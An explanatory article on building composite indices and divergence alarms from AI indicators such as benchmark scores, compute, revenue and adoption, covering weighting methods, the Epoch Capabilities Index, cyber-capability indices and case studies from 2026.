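# Composite AI warning indices and indicator divergence as alarms

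## Two ways to raise an alarm from several AI indicators

Composite indices and divergence alarms are two ways of turning several measurements of artificial intelligence (AI) into a warning. Researchers, companies and governments want warnings because some changes in AI could leave little time to respond, for example if AI systems began to speed up the research that produces their successors. Nobody can observe such a change directly, so people use indicators, which are quantities measured repeatedly because they may reveal a change in AI capability or risk.

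A composite index combines several indicators into one score using a fixed formula, most simply an average. It signals an alarm when the score crosses a chosen threshold or starts to rise faster. The other approach tracks the indicators separately and signals an alarm when they diverge, meaning that two or more depart from their usual relationship. The simplest case is a rise in capability while compute (the computing power used for AI) or revenue stays flat.

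### The main families of indicator

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Strong models soon reach full marks on any single benchmark, so analysts often combine many. The research group Epoch AI does this in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is scaled so that OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026.

The time horizon measures a model's capability by the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a stated success rate. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR, an evaluation nonprofit, estimates it. METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's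 capability measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about one working week, and the frontier time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is an input to AI rather than a result of it. Developers seldom disclose it for recent models, so outsiders use proxies such as the stock of chips. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips was doubling every 10 months.

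Price links the input to the result. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They also warned that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from more expensive models, so top scores alone give a distorted picture of how much performance a dollar buys. In September 2026, the model-testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 at its highest setting cost $3.76 per test task to run, 20% more than its predecessor.

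Three more families of indicators measure what happens once models are in use outside the laboratory. Revenue is what customers pay. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the commentator Benjamin Todd estimated that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, was growing eightfold on an annualised basis in early 2026. Adoption is how many people or firms use AI, and how much. Todd estimated that use of Gemini was growing faster than use of OpenAI's products but more slowly than use of Anthropic's. Field productivity is the extra work that people get done with AI in their jobs, and it is the hardest to measure. Anthropic's researchers told the company that its Mythos model made them about four times as productive, while Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research put the true gain at about 1.6 times. There is good reason to distrust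 such self-reports, because participants in a study from early 2025 gave estimates of AI's effect on their working time that were too favourable by an average of 40 percentage points (METR, 2026).

### Standardised scores and correlation

Indicators measured in index points, hours and dollars can't be averaged or compared directly, so analysts usually convert each one to a standardised score, which is the number of standard deviations it is above or below its usual value. The standard deviation measures how much the indicator typically varies. If compute usually grows by 20% a quarter, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, then a quarter of 30% growth has a standardised score of +2, and a quarter of 20% growth has a score of 0.

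Correlation measures how closely two indicators move together, on a scale from −1 to +1. At +1 they rise and fall in exact step, at 0 the movements of one don't help predict those of the other, and at −1 one falls whenever the other rises. Almost every quantity connected with AI has grown, and two growing totals will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated. Correlating their growth rates instead avoids most of this problem.

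### What each alarm picks up

A divergence alarm needs a baseline, which is the relation expected between indicators when nothing unusual is happening. The residual is an indicator's observed value minus the value the baseline predicts. If capability and compute scores are standardised and have a correlation of *r*, the simplest baseline predicts a capability score of *r* times the compute score. The residual then has a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²).

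Suppose quarterly growth in capability and quarterly growth in compute have a correlation of 0.9. "Flat" compute here means compute that grows at its usual rate. Under the alarm rule, indicators count as a warning when a result lies more than 2 standard deviations from normal. The table gives three invented quarters, with the average and the residual each measured in its own standard deviations.

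| Quarter | Capability | Compute | Average | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability jumps, compute flat | +1.5 | 0 | +0.8 | **+3.4** |
| Both surge together | +2.5 | +2.5 | **+2.6** | +0.6 |
| Compute jumps, capability flat | 0 | +1.5 | +0.8 | **−3.1** |

In the first quarter, the divergence alarm sounds but the average stays well below the line, because the flat compute figure dilutes the jump in capability. In the second, capability and compute both grow far faster than usual. The average catches this, but divergence alone would miss it, because compute accounts for nearly all of the extra capability and the residual is tiny. The first and third quarters have the same average, although the first has a jump in capability that compute doesn't explain and the third has extra compute that has not yet raised capability, so only the residual distinguishes them.

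These results depend heavily on the correlation, because a gap between two indicators means little unless they used to move together. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.9, the first quarter's residual would be only 1.6 standard deviations and the alarm would not go off.

The same arithmetic works with revenue in place of compute, but the interpretation changes. Capability that outpaces compute suggests a change in how developers make models, whereas capability that outpaces revenue is more likely to be explained by the tests or by customers' behavior.

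An alarm rule can be judged by its false alarm rate and its detection delay. The false alarm rate is the share of periods without a real change in which the alarm sounds. The detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. Improving one usually worsens the other. If an indicator follows a bell curve, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean gives a false alarm in about 2.3% of quiet quarters, or about once in eleven years. Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts that to about one quarter in 740, but a moderate change may then take several quarters to trigger the alarm. For AI, there is little data to check these rates against. The current era began in September 2024, when reasoning models arrived, which work through a problem at length before answering, and it has only nine quarters of data.

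### Why capability can pull away

A gap between indicators has several possible causes, and the alarm does not show which one is responsible. If capability has grown faster than compute, researchers may have found better algorithms and so raised algorithmic efficiency, which is how little training compute is needed to reach a given capability. The price of a fixed score should then fall even faster than the usual 5 to 10 times a year. Another possibility is that AI is speeding up AI research. This worries people most, because better models would then help produce still better ones. In the first months, it would look just like a run of good ideas from human researchers. Whether the gap kept widening would later distinguish the two.

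When revenue stays flat, slow adoption is an obvious possible explanation. The economist Benjamin Jones models the general problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), where AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. If AI designs drug candidates ten times faster but clinical trials take as long as before, patients see little difference for years. The capability is still real, and results should catch up as the bottlenecks ease.

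When developers game benchmarks, they create a gap between indicators that should never close. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks, which makes its index overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (those anyone can download) do this more aggressively. A milder form of gaming is to aim training at whatever is easy to score. Epoch AI examined several capability measures separately and found that progress had accelerated on three, with the gains concentrated in programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers. It found no acceleration on a fourth, the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML V2, but only about a year of that benchmark's data predates reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a modest speed-up. Still, the pattern fits a real but narrow advance better than a general one.

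Lastly, the data may be bad. METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on its older set of tasks, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had affected its measurements. Compute data can also be bad. If a developer quietly trains a much larger model, outsiders see the gain in capability but not the compute that produced it.

### Who uses which approach

Composite indices are in regular public use. Epoch AI now builds the ECI from 41 benchmarks. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, and Anthropic maintains the Anthropic ECI (AECI), which adds the company's internal benchmarks. All three measure only capability, not compute, revenue or adoption. None therefore combines the different families of indicator, but any of them could supply the capability half of a divergence alarm.

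Todd's spring 2026 essay illustrates the side-by-side method. Anthropic had released Mythos about two months after its previous model, but Mythos represented roughly six months of progress on the AECI. Todd asked whether AI-driven research could explain the jump, which would require Anthropic to be progressing about three times as fast as before. Making researchers 1.6 times as productive would raise the overall pace to only about 1.2 times its previous rate, because research also needs compute. Anthropic estimated that even the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would less than double the pace. AI-driven research therefore couldn't explain the whole jump, and Todd thought the most likely other causes were chance, a laggard catching up, and an unusually large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as its predecessor, which suggested it may have been about five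 times the size.

The other indicators were ambiguous too. Revenue growth had risen, but partly because Anthropic was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. As Anthropic's share of the total grew, combined growth would rise even if neither company sped up. The rental price of computing power, which usually falls by about 30% a year, had risen by 30% in four months. Either an increase in the value of AI labour or a temporary shortage could explain that rise.

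Todd concluded that it was too early to tell and listed what to watch, including whether the next big releases would also land above the ECI trend. Epoch AI's ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and a line of that slope through GPT-5 predicts 161.7 for June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 0.8 points above the line. The usual scatter of earlier record-holders around the line is a little over one point, so there was no alarm on this index. However, Epoch AI's trend series includes Fable 5 itself, which biases the check towards finding no alarm.

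The essay also shows how easily two readings can be mistaken for independent evidence. Todd contrasted the jump on the AECI with an outside estimate that put Mythos in line with the trend on Epoch AI's scale. A reader replied that both used the same Anthropic data, which the outside estimate had only converted.

Ramez Naam, who made that conversion, has since focused on the gap between benchmarks and real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for real work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. METR has always said that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, so some constant ratio is to be expected, and a large gap alone is not a divergence. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, which would be a divergence from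 the usual relation.

METR has come closest to a systematic comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing benchmark results alongside training compute, headcount and AI use. They estimated that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. The estimate appeared in November 2026, a long detection delay of about a year from the date from which they measured the faster growth.

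Anthropic also has an alarm rule in force, an "early warning threshold" for automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If evaluators with inside access cannot tell whether models have crossed the threshold, the rule needs more precise wording.

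None of these works contains a formal divergence alarm for AI, with a fitted baseline, a stated threshold and a tested false alarm rate. Outsiders would struggle to get the data to build one. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

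## How composite indices are built and weighted

Building a composite index involves a series of choices, each of which can change the date on which an alarm sounds. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre wrote the standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). It covers country rankings, but its main steps also apply to AI: choosing the indicators, putting them on one scale, weighting them, combining them, and testing how much the result depends on those choices.

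### Choosing indicators and putting them on one scale

The OECD advises builders to define what the index should measure before picking indicators, and to check that inputs and outputs match the definition. Training compute is an input, so it doesn't belong in an index of capability. For the ECI, Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, widely used and unsaturated, meaning the best models don't yet score near 100%. It also keeps some older, easier benchmarks, because a wide range of difficulty makes the estimates more precise.

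Most collections of AI data have gaps, since nobody runs every model on every test. An index builder who wants a simple average must either drop the incomplete models or fill the gaps with estimates (imputation). The OECD warns that imputation is dangerous when the reason for a gap is related to the missing value itself. This can happen with AI, because a developer may publish good scores and leave out bad ones.

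The indicators then need a common scale. Standardised scores are one option. Another is min-max scaling, (x − min)/(max − min), which places each value between the lowest and highest on record. It works badly for an indicator that keeps setting records, because each new record changes the index's past values. If an indicator has ranged from 20 to 60 and then reaches 100, the old high of 60 drops from 1 to 0.5. Fixing the range in advance avoids this, as does standardising with the mean and standard deviation of an earlier period. Ranking the models is simpler still, but ranks discard the size of each gap, so they would not show a sudden doubling in the pace of progress. Quantities that grow by multiplication, such as compute and time horizons, are best entered as logarithms, so that each doubling adds the same amount.

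### Setting the weights

The simplest index is a weighted sum, w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ, where each z is an indicator's standardised score and the weights w add up to 1. The OECD points out that the weights in such a sum are rates of exchange between indicators, although people usually choose them to express importance. If coding has a weight of 0.3 and mathematics 0.1, a rise of one standard deviation in coding offsets a fall of three in mathematics.

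Most indices use equal weights, w = 1/n, so the choice of indicators determines how much each subject counts. An index with three coding benchmarks and one memory benchmark gives coding 75% of the weight. Correlated indicators can also distort the weights, because an index with two indicators of the same thing counts it twice. Epoch AI found an average correlation of 0.73 between the orders in which different benchmarks rank models, so some double counting is almost unavoidable. Sorting the benchmarks by subject may not help much. Pairs from different subjects had a higher median correlation (0.79) than pairs from the same subject (0.68), although few models had scores on both benchmarks in each pair. A high correlation also doesn't prove that one indicator is redundant. In the OECD's example, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88 in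 2003, but they arguably measure different things.

Experts can set the weights instead. In a budget allocation, each expert distributes 100 points among the indicators, and each indicator's weight is its average share of the points. The OECD considers this suitable for at most 10 to 12 indicators, far fewer than the ECI's 41 benchmarks, because a longer list overtaxes the experts. The result also depends on who sits on the panel, because cybersecurity specialists and labour economists would probably build different alarms from the same data.

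Principal component analysis takes the weights from the data. It finds the weighted sum that varies most, on the condition that the squares of the weights add up to 1. If R is the table of correlations between the indicators, the weights w satisfy Rw = λw for the largest possible λ. Indicators that move together get large weights, and one that moves on its own gets a small weight. For example, if two of three indicators have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and 0.1 with the third, their weights, rescaled to add up to 1, are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. This is sensible for summarising a common trend, but it is a serious flaw in an early-warning index, where the indicator that starts to move alone may be the warning.

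If the index is meant to predict something, the analyst can fit the weights to past outcomes. For a measurable outcome y, such as the next quarter's revenue growth, least-squares regression picks the weights that minimise the sum of (y − w₀ − w₁z₁ − … − wₙzₙ)² over all past periods. For an event that either happens or doesn't, logistic regression turns the weighted sum into a probability. Fitted weights have a clear justification, but they require a long record, and the current era of AI covers only nine quarters. With 41 indicators and nine observations, infinitely many sets of weights would fit the past data perfectly but give different predictions.

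Item response theory comes from educational testing, where examiners use it to compare students who took different tests. The analyst jointly estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty, and those estimates determine how much each question counts. In its simplest form, the method assumes that a single number can describe a student's ability. Epoch AI builds the ECI this way, treating AI models as the students and whole benchmarks as the questions.

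### Arithmetic and geometric means

A weighted sum is an arithmetic mean, and it allows full compensation, meaning that a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another. The geometric mean instead raises each indicator to the power of its weight and multiplies the results: x₁^(w₁) × x₂^(w₂) × … × xₙ^(wₙ).

The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka lists the four category scores behind Mistral Large 4's total on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: 40.6 for knowledge work, 18.9 for coding, 13.0 for science and 31.7 for general ability. Their arithmetic mean is 26.0 and their geometric mean is 23.7. If the science score fell by 5 points, a 5-point rise in knowledge work would restore the arithmetic mean, but it would take a 25-point rise to restore the geometric mean.

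This stops strong results from hiding weak ones. The geometric mean is therefore a good choice when lacking one skill makes the others much less useful, as when asking whether AI could replace a whole worker. But in a warning index it can hide a dangerous strength. A model that scores 90 for hacking and 10 in each of three other fields has an arithmetic mean of 30 but a geometric mean of only 17, so it looks less worrying than a model that scores 30 in all four. People monitoring dangerous capabilities usually need an index that keeps weak results from hiding strong ones.

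The geometric mean works only with positive numbers. Standardised scores are unsuitable because about half of them are negative, and a single zero makes the whole index zero. The OECD describes other methods that rule out compensation by using only the order of the scores, but these discard the size of any change.

### How a change of weights reverses a ranking

Two reasonable sets of weights can rank different models first. Artificial Analysis publishes separate indices for several professions, and its *Capability Indexes Methodology* bases the weights on how often each capability comes up in a profession's real tasks. The table applies two of these weightings to two invented models.

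| | Model A | Model B | Weight in finance | Weight in strategy and operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 70 | 50 | 15% | 0% |
| Using business software | 40 | 60 | 10% | 35% |
| Everything else | 60 | 60 | 75% | 65% |
| **Finance score** | **59.5** | 58.5 | | |
| **Strategy and operations score** | 53.0 | **60.0** | | |

Model A scores higher whenever reasoning is weighted more heavily than business software. Neither set of weights is wrong, but an alarm set at 59 would sound for Model A under one set and for Model B under the other.

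The choice of weights can also change how real models rank. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a general ECI of 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 a general ECI of 164. On software benchmarks alone, Astra scored 164 and Fable 167. Someone who fears that AI will automate its own development has good reason to give software extra weight, and would have ranked Fable first.

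The OECD recommends that builders recalculate an index many times, leaving out different indicators and changing the scaling, the weights and the type of mean, and then publish the range of results. For an index used as an alarm, this would mean recalculating the date on which the alarm goes off.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the ECI. The team came from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which funded the work. One equation predicts the score of a model *m* on a benchmark *b*:

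score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope. The S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

The slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model with an ECI of 150 should score 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI separates models of similar ability more sharply, but only over a narrow range.

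Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. About four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, but the method still works if the tests overlap. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results link A to C. The team excluded any model with three or fewer benchmark results, because these provide few links. They then adjusted all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values.

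The equation doesn't fix the scale. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so it makes no sense to call one model 10% more capable than another. Rates of growth and differences between models can still be compared, which is enough for an alarm meant to detect acceleration.

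The equation has no explicit weights, but some benchmarks have more influence than others. If the difficulties and slopes stay fixed, the least-squares estimate of a model's capability responds to its score on each benchmark in proportion to α_b × p × (1 − p), where α_b is the benchmark's slope and p is the predicted score. This is largest for steep benchmarks on which the model is predicted to score about 50%, and close to zero where the prediction is near 0% or 100%. For a model with an ECI of 145, ARC-AGI has about 2.6 times as much influence as WeirdML. For a model at 174, ARC-AGI is almost saturated, and WeirdML has more than ten times as much influence.

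The weights therefore change automatically as models improve, and nobody has to retire old benchmarks. But scores at the frontier depend mostly on the hardest and newest benchmarks, which also have the least data. Ho and colleagues thought their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks were probably too high, since few models had yet done well on them.

The way questions are grouped into benchmarks also affects the weighting. The fit adds one squared error for each benchmark score, so MMLU, a broad test of knowledge with about 16,000 questions, gets no extra weight for its size. If Epoch AI split a benchmark into two halves of similar difficulty, each model would get about the same score on both, and the same error would enter the sum twice, doubling the benchmark's influence. Standard item response theory avoids this by using the result on each question. Ho and colleagues used average scores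 because many benchmarks don't publish results for individual questions.

The team tested how much the choice of benchmarks mattered by refitting the model 100 times, each time with some benchmarks dropped at random. The median growth in capability was 0.54 units a year on the paper's original scale, almost the same as the 0.55 from the full set. However, the middle 95% of results ran from 0.43 to 0.64, so two careful observers using different benchmarks could have reached estimates of the speed of progress that differed by almost 50%. The shape of the curve mattered less, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% predicted scores about as well.

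Ho and colleagues also checked for signs of gaming by dividing recent benchmarks into those that leading developers report in their own publications and those that they don't. Models' estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, equal to two or three months of progress. Random divisions produced gaps that large about a fifth of the time, so the result is suggestive at best.

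The best evidence that the index measures something real is its relationship to a measure outside its own benchmarks. In models held out from the fit, the capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. Time horizons come mostly from software tasks, though, so this is weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

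Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian model, which estimates a range of plausible values for each score. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, cited better-justified uncertainty estimates as a reason for the change. The equation is the same, but each benchmark now has its own noise level, so erratic benchmarks have less influence. The new model can't handle scores of exactly 0% or 100%, so Epoch AI changes them to 0.1% and 99.9%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objected that this seemingly trivial choice affects the results. A likely reason is that the new model uses the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%. Moving a score from 99.9% to 99.99% barely changes a squared error, but it changes that logarithm by 2.3.

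In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new ECI record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Less than three weeks earlier, it had ranked GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 joint first, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 just behind on 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Lee had given Fable 5.1 a score of 164. Epoch AI estimates all the scores together, so new results for one model can shift the others, and a change of method can shift them all. The second score would have triggered an alarm set at 165, but the first would not. Anyone who uses the ECI with a fixed threshold should save each published version and decide in advance which version the threshold applies to.

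### Fixed weights, equal domains and separate scales

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is easier to check because it is a weighted average with published weights. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1, which has nine evaluations in four categories of equal weight.

| Category | Evaluations and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
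| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 15%, Terminal-Bench 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt 10% |
| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

Fixing the share of each category solves the ECI's double-counting problem. If Artificial Analysis split a coding benchmark in two, coding would still make up a quarter of the index. But a benchmark's influence depends on how widely models' scores vary as well as on its weight. If models range from 0% to 80% on a benchmark with a weight of 10%, it can separate them by 8 index points. A benchmark with a weight of 15% can separate them by less than one point if they all score between 40% and 45%.

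Scaling a benchmark's results for an index can involve a lot of judgement, as AA-Briefcase shows. Its results are Elo ratings, based on comparisons of two models' work on the same task. To turn a rating into a score, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000, so 100 rating points add 0.75 points to the index. The company may change those two numbers as models improve. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because they have no natural 0% and 100%.

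Saturation is a bigger problem for fixed weights. As models approach full marks on a benchmark, its contribution to the index stops rising, and progress seems to slow even if it hasn't. The usual remedy is to add harder tests and publish a new version of the index. Unless someone reruns the old models on the new version, scores from before and after the change are not comparable, and an alarm based on the trend has to start again.

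*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, takes its components from a theory of human intelligence, so the list doesn't depend on which benchmarks happen to exist. It divides cognition into ten domains, such as mathematics, reading and writing, and visual processing, and gives each one 10% of the total. Equal weighting is a strong assumption, and high scores in some domains can fully offset low scores in others. A model with full marks in nine domains and no ability to store long-term memories would score 90%, although it would forget everything it learned on the job. The paper did in fact give GPT-5 a zero for storing long-term memories. A geometric mean would have made GPT-5's total zero, which would be no more informative.

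The OECD's AI Capability Indicators rate AI on nine separate scales, including language, vision and problem solving, with five levels on each. The ratings aren't combined into a total, so nobody has to decide how to weight vision against language, and strength on one scale can't hide weakness on another. However, the scales are coarse. AI can improve a great deal without reaching the next level, so the indicators are much better for describing where AI stands than for detecting that progress has sped up.

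### Indices of risk

The Cyber ECI is the closest thing to a risk index built with the same statistical care. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so the cyber version adds 34 and refits the equation. Epoch AI scales each specialised index to rise at the same overall pace as the general one, which is a major limitation for early warning. The Cyber ECI would show a sudden jump in hacking ability, but it would not reveal if hacking improved steadily faster than everything else.

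Booz Allen's *Cyber Weapon Index* tests models in realistic computer environments and publishes two component scores. One measures how well a model finds flaws in real software, and the other measures how far it can get through a complete cyber intrusion on its own.

Both indices measure what models can do. Risk also depends on who can use a model, what they want, whether its safeguards hold and how well the targets defend themselves. Combining those factors requires weights, and there is little data to fit them to. Researchers can run more benchmarks, but they have to wait for real incidents, which are few and differ greatly from one another. The companies and victims involved don't always disclose incidents. Successful safeguards also distort the record, because a dangerous capability that defenders contained looks harmless in the data.

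There are no data on the worst outcomes. If a record contains no catastrophes, a logistic regression can fit it almost perfectly by predicting a probability close to zero in every period, whatever weights it gives the indicators. Builders can set the weights by judgement, and public risk clocks rely heavily on it. Builders could instead fit the weights to smaller and more frequent outcomes, such as successful break-ins during controlled tests, but would then have to assume that the same indicators predict the rare disasters.

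## What an average hides

An average discards the disagreement between its indicators, and a short equation gives the exact size of the loss. Take n standardised scores, x₁ to xₙ, with average x̄. Each score equals the average plus its own distance from the average. Squaring the scores and adding them up gives:

Σxᵢ² = n·x̄² + Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The cross term is zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero. The left side is the total movement of the indicators. On the right, n·x̄² is the common part, which is large when the indicators move together, and Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² is the disagreement part. An equal-weight index keeps only x̄, so it loses the disagreement part.

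The table applies this to four invented quarters. The scores describe growth, so −1 means that an indicator grew more slowly than usual.

| Quarter | Capability | Compute | Revenue | Adoption | Index (x̄) | Common part | Disagreement part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Capability surges, the rest slow | +3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Capability slumps, the rest speed up | −3 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
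| Everything speeds up | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +2 | 16 | 0 |

A rise of three standard deviations in capability would be remarkable on its own. But slightly slow growth in the other three indicators cancels it and leaves the index at 0, the same value as when nothing has moved.

Such a quarter would be very surprising, but the disagreement doesn't show up in the index. If the scores follow bell curves and are unrelated to one another, the disagreement part reaches 12 about once in 135 quarters. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, it does so about once in 40,000.

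Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. With weights w₁ to wₙ, any set of indicator movements xᵢ for which Σwᵢxᵢ = 0 leaves the index unchanged. Suppose capability has a weight of 0.4 and the other three indicators have weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The surge in the table now moves the index to +0.6, but a quarter with capability at +3 and the rest at −2 gives 0. An index of 41 indicators has 40 independent directions of movement that leave it unchanged. The geometric mean has the same weakness, since with equal weights, doubling one indicator offsets halving another.

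A similar cancellation occurs in the ECI, although it isn't a weighted sum. Under its original least-squares method, a model's capability estimate is the value at which its weighted residuals add up to roughly zero. A model that scores above its predictions in coding and equally far below them in vision therefore gets about the same ECI as one that matches every prediction.

### Claudiness

Real benchmark data show at least one such pattern. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied principal component analysis to the scores behind the ECI, using only benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight results. The first component explained about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, so it resembled a plain average, and Burnham interpreted it as general capability.

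The method then finds a second weighted sum, or component, that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. It had positive weights on tests of acting on a computer, including workplace tasks (0.42) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It had negative weights on video understanding (−0.35), visual physics (−0.28) and the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague recognised the profile as Claude's. Burnham called the component "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring were all OpenAI's.

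Principal components are constructed so that movement along one leaves the others unchanged. A developer could therefore make its models score much higher on "Claudiness", the component for how Claude-like a model is, with better computer skills and worse vision, without changing their score on the general component. However, Burnham compared Claudiness with components from random data of the same shape and found it only borderline significant.

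The ECI's residuals support the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues found that the single capability number fit well overall, explaining 81% of the variation on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores. But on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower than predicted and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher. On GeoBench, which tests more than text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. The team considered this weak evidence that Google and Anthropic optimise for different skills.

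According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), most generations of Claude have scored higher on software than their general ECI would suggest. A lasting offset like this belongs in the baseline and shouldn't trigger an alarm. The gap in mathematics, however, may be closing. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics, while earlier models had larger gaps. The general ECI does not show this change in the relation between indicators.

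Researchers disagree about how many factors explain language models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two analyses from 2023. Burnell and colleagues found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one.

### People and models on four scales

The disagreement is much larger when people take the same tests. Most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI and close to random guessing on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Many AI models show the opposite pattern, so no single scale can rank people and models correctly on both.

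A 2026 extension of the ECI gives each test-taker, human or machine, four abilities instead of one. Each benchmark has a weight for every ability, and the weighted sum of the abilities determines the predicted score. The four abilities that emerged were fluid intelligence (abstract puzzles), scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capability (long practical tasks) and skill at older question-and-answer tests. Separating them shows differences that one combined score would hide. In summer 2026, the best models were probably ahead of every human group on science, including committees of experts, and about level with skilled generalists on agentic tasks. On fluid intelligence, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts.

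The extra detail requires more data than anyone has. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The fit became stable only after the model's builders assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that new models usually improve on their predecessors. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. The four-ability model still lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another within each benchmark, because a version that didn't allow this did not converge.

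### Claude Mythos Preview and the cyber index

Claude Mythos Preview is the clearest real case of a jump that a general index missed. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but gave it only to selected partners because of its capabilities, especially in hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

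Much of the jump came from four sets of tests. ExploitBench asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, a JavaScript engine used in web browsers, and ExploitGym does the same with 898 flaws in various programs. The other two were simulated networks built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and a collection of 405 smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that thieves had already exploited. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow a full attack, so Epoch AI counted 65% as full marks and found that any ceiling of 50% or more gave similar results.

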